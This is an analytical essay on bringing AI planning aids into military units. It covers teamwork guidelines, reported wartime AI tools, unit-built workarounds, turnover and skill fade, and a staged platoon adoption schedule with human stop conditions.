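Under time pressure, people attend to fewer cues and consider fewer alternatives, and stress makes them more committed to their initial choice. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) presents six guidelines drawn from earlier research and two workshops with specialists. The examples below apply them to a platoon leader using planning software.

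| Guideline | Example |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | The software forecasts when several decisions will fall due together |
| Adaptive task allocation | The leader agrees beforehand which small timing changes the software may make when she is busy |
| Prepared routines | On the command "withdraw", the software shows only the two nearest covered routes |
| Adaptability of informing and performing | During a move, the screen shows the next turn and leaves the reasons for later |
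| Trust calibration | Before departure, the software asks what would make the chosen route unsafe |
| Continuous monitoring | After each mission, the platoon reviews errors, delays and fatigue |

Prepared routines are the most useful of these guidelines for a small unit, since people work them out in advance, while they can still think clearly. The guidelines can also conflict. Prompts that make people question a recommendation take time, so they belong before departure. Adaptive allocation can surprise the leader unless she knows in advance what will trigger it. Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found efficiency gains from adaptive allocation in a real command setting, but they report no trial of the six guidelines together.

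### How tools reached units in 2026

Wartime units don't always introduce an agent in a careful sequence. In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who led US Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee that his command had used an AI tool since the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). The tool converted top-secret intelligence about threats into a form that aircrews could receive. Conley said this took people 20 to 30 minutes and the AI two or three seconds.

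Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. A warning that arrives 20 minutes earlier could plainly save aircraft, but Conley leads the organisation that built the tool. Seck gives no count of the aircraft saved, false warnings, missed threats or secrets released by mistake. It is also not clear how anyone estimated the number of aircraft Iran would have hit without the tool.

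Introducing the tool on the first day may still have been right, because crews would otherwise have flown without timely warnings. A unit in that position can run the old method alongside the tool. The staff's version arrives 20 minutes later, which is too late to help the crew in danger, but it can reveal an error before the software repeats it all day.

A pilot programme in the Pacific had staff work without computers before it introduced software. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes how Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, hid his colleagues' computers. He wrote their tasks on whiteboards and made them walk to the operations centre to deliver their work. When a colleague could say what they needed a computer for, he returned it with only the program for that task. He gave back the data-analysis and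 AI platforms after staff asked for a way to work faster.

This gave the command a record of what people needed to do and made staff do their tasks without software. Joshua Hobgood of Amazon Web Services, who worked with Selvam, expects commanders to specify who does what, for example by giving people six of ten tasks and agents the other four. Both men described the programme at an Amazon event, and Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon. The account includes no figures for errors, plan quality or time saved.

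Elsewhere, the number of users has grown quickly. Siegel's *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI "Data Minutes" for Multi-Domain Missions* reports that US Army Pacific opens every commander's update with a discussion of ways to use AI. It also quotes a Pentagon official's estimate that the department gained about 1,420,000 AI users in a year, an increase of 1,775%. That implies growth from about 80,000 users to 1.5 million, so roughly 19 in 20 had less than a year's experience. The estimate shows how much training the department needs, but it doesn't measure whether the software helps.

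### Workarounds, turnover and updates

Units also build tools for themselves. The US Marine Corps encourages this through digital transformation teams, which it had placed in six organisations by February 2026. Captain Christopher Clark, an AI lead for the Marines, said embedded Marines should write "potentially disposable code" for a local problem, use it and move on, according to FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines’ AI Strategy* (2026). *Inaugural USMC-NPS AI Fellowship Advances AI Workforce, Applications* (Padeken, 2026) describes a corporal in a maintenance unit who used a five-month fellowship to work on a language-model tool for paperwork. The claim that it could save significant time is a forecast by his programme's leader.

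Someone close to a problem may well solve it faster than a distant contractor, but code meant to be temporary can stay in use and become dangerous. Suppose a Marine writes a short program that converts map coordinates before the planning software reads them. It works, so everyone uses it, and then he moves to another unit. Later, a software update changes the coordinate format, and the forgotten program starts putting every route 200 metres too far east.

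Some workarounds involve no code. For example, a soldier may enter a false start time if the software refuses to plan a patrol with less than an hour's notice. Workarounds like this show what is wrong with the software, and soldiers would hide them if they were banned. A unit should record each one, name an owner, set a date for removing it and include it in tests.

Units also lose what they have learned through turnover. If a third of a unit's planners leave each year, regardless of how long they have served, 44% of the original group remain after two years. Most of the staff will then have missed the early failures from which their colleagues learned when to be careful. A written log of failures helps, but newcomers should also rehearse some of them.

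The same turnover can remove the skill of planning by hand. People forget skills they don't use, as the National Academies committee feared, and newcomers who join after the software is introduced may never learn them. An officer who has only ever edited the software's routes may not recognise an impossible one, which an experienced officer can still do even after losing some speed. The amount of hand planning needed to prevent this is a matter of judgment. Having staff produce a complete plan without the software at regular intervals, and timing them, would at least show whether the skill is fading.

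A software update can do harm even when it makes the agent more reliable overall. The operator described earlier accepted all 60 of her agent's dry-weather routes unchecked, examined the 40 it proposed after rain, and made 92 correct decisions. If an update made the agent 85% reliable in both conditions, its overall reliability would rise from 80% to 85%. But if she kept her old habits, she would accept nine bad dry-weather routes instead of three. Assuming she checked the others as well as before, she would make only about 87 correct decisions.

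### A schedule for one platoon

Suppose an infantry platoon of three squads introduces a planning aid that proposes routes and timings. The platoon leader makes the decisions, the platoon sergeant acts as handler, and an officer from outside the platoon grades the plans. The times and thresholds below are judgments that a real unit would adjust to its missions and risks.

| Weeks | What the platoon does | It moves on when | It stops or goes back when |
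|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Explain limits | Leaders study the aid's record and the data it lacks | They can name the situations where they must not use it | The developer has no record for similar ground |
| 2–3: Practise | They plan old missions, first with a trainer's guidance and then freely | They check routes without a reminder | They can't plan and check in the time available |
| 4: Rehearse failures | A trainer plants ten serious errors and switches the aid off twice | They catch at least nine and finish both plans by hand | They miss two or more errors, or can't finish by hand |
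| 5–10: Run in parallel | The leader plans 30 missions by hand before seeing the aid's plans, and the platoon uses only hers | The aid makes no more than one serious error, and its developers have fixed the cause | The aid makes a second serious error |
| 11–16: Grant narrow authority | The aid drafts supply runs on surveyed roads, and the leader approves each one; she plans every fifth run by hand | Six weeks pass without a stop | A serious error gets past the leader, or the aid sends a route she hasn't approved |
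| 17: Review | The outside officer compares errors and total planning time with the records from weeks 5–10 | The aid saves time after checking, with no more errors | Planning by hand takes 25% longer than before |
| 18 onwards: Widen or withdraw | The platoon adds one kind of mission, which starts with a parallel run | The new task passes the same stages | The saving disappears or any earlier stop condition recurs |

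In the parallel stage, the leader plans first so that the aid's answer can't influence hers. This doubles some of the work, but it lets the platoon compare her answers with the aid's on its own missions and keeps her in practice.

Withdrawing the aid after two serious errors in 30 plans is a compromise between losing a good tool and keeping a bad one. If 2% of its plans had a serious error, there would be at least one such plan in 30 about 45% of the time, so withdrawing the aid after one error would often mean losing a fairly good tool. There would be two or more only 12% of the time. If the rate were 10%, there would be two or more about 82% of the time, so a platoon using the two-error limit would withdraw most bad tools but not all. One platoon's 30 plans are too few to establish that the aid is safe, so several platoons should pool their results before any of them relies on it for more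 dangerous work.

The rule is stricter once people act on the plans. If the leader misses even one serious error, the platoon stops all use of the aid, because both the aid and the human check have failed. The platoon goes back to planning by hand while the outside officer investigates the error. If the leader was too busy to check, the unit has to change her workload before it blames the software.

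Some events require the platoon to repeat earlier steps even when nothing has gone wrong. A new platoon leader repeats the first four weeks in a shortened form and plans five missions in parallel. After a software update, the aid replans the 30 stored missions, and the platoon runs it in parallel for ten new ones. Anyone in the platoon can report a stop condition, and the leader can stop using the aid at any time. Only the company commander can restart it, because a leader with an order due in an hour has too strong an incentive to dismiss the last error as an exception.
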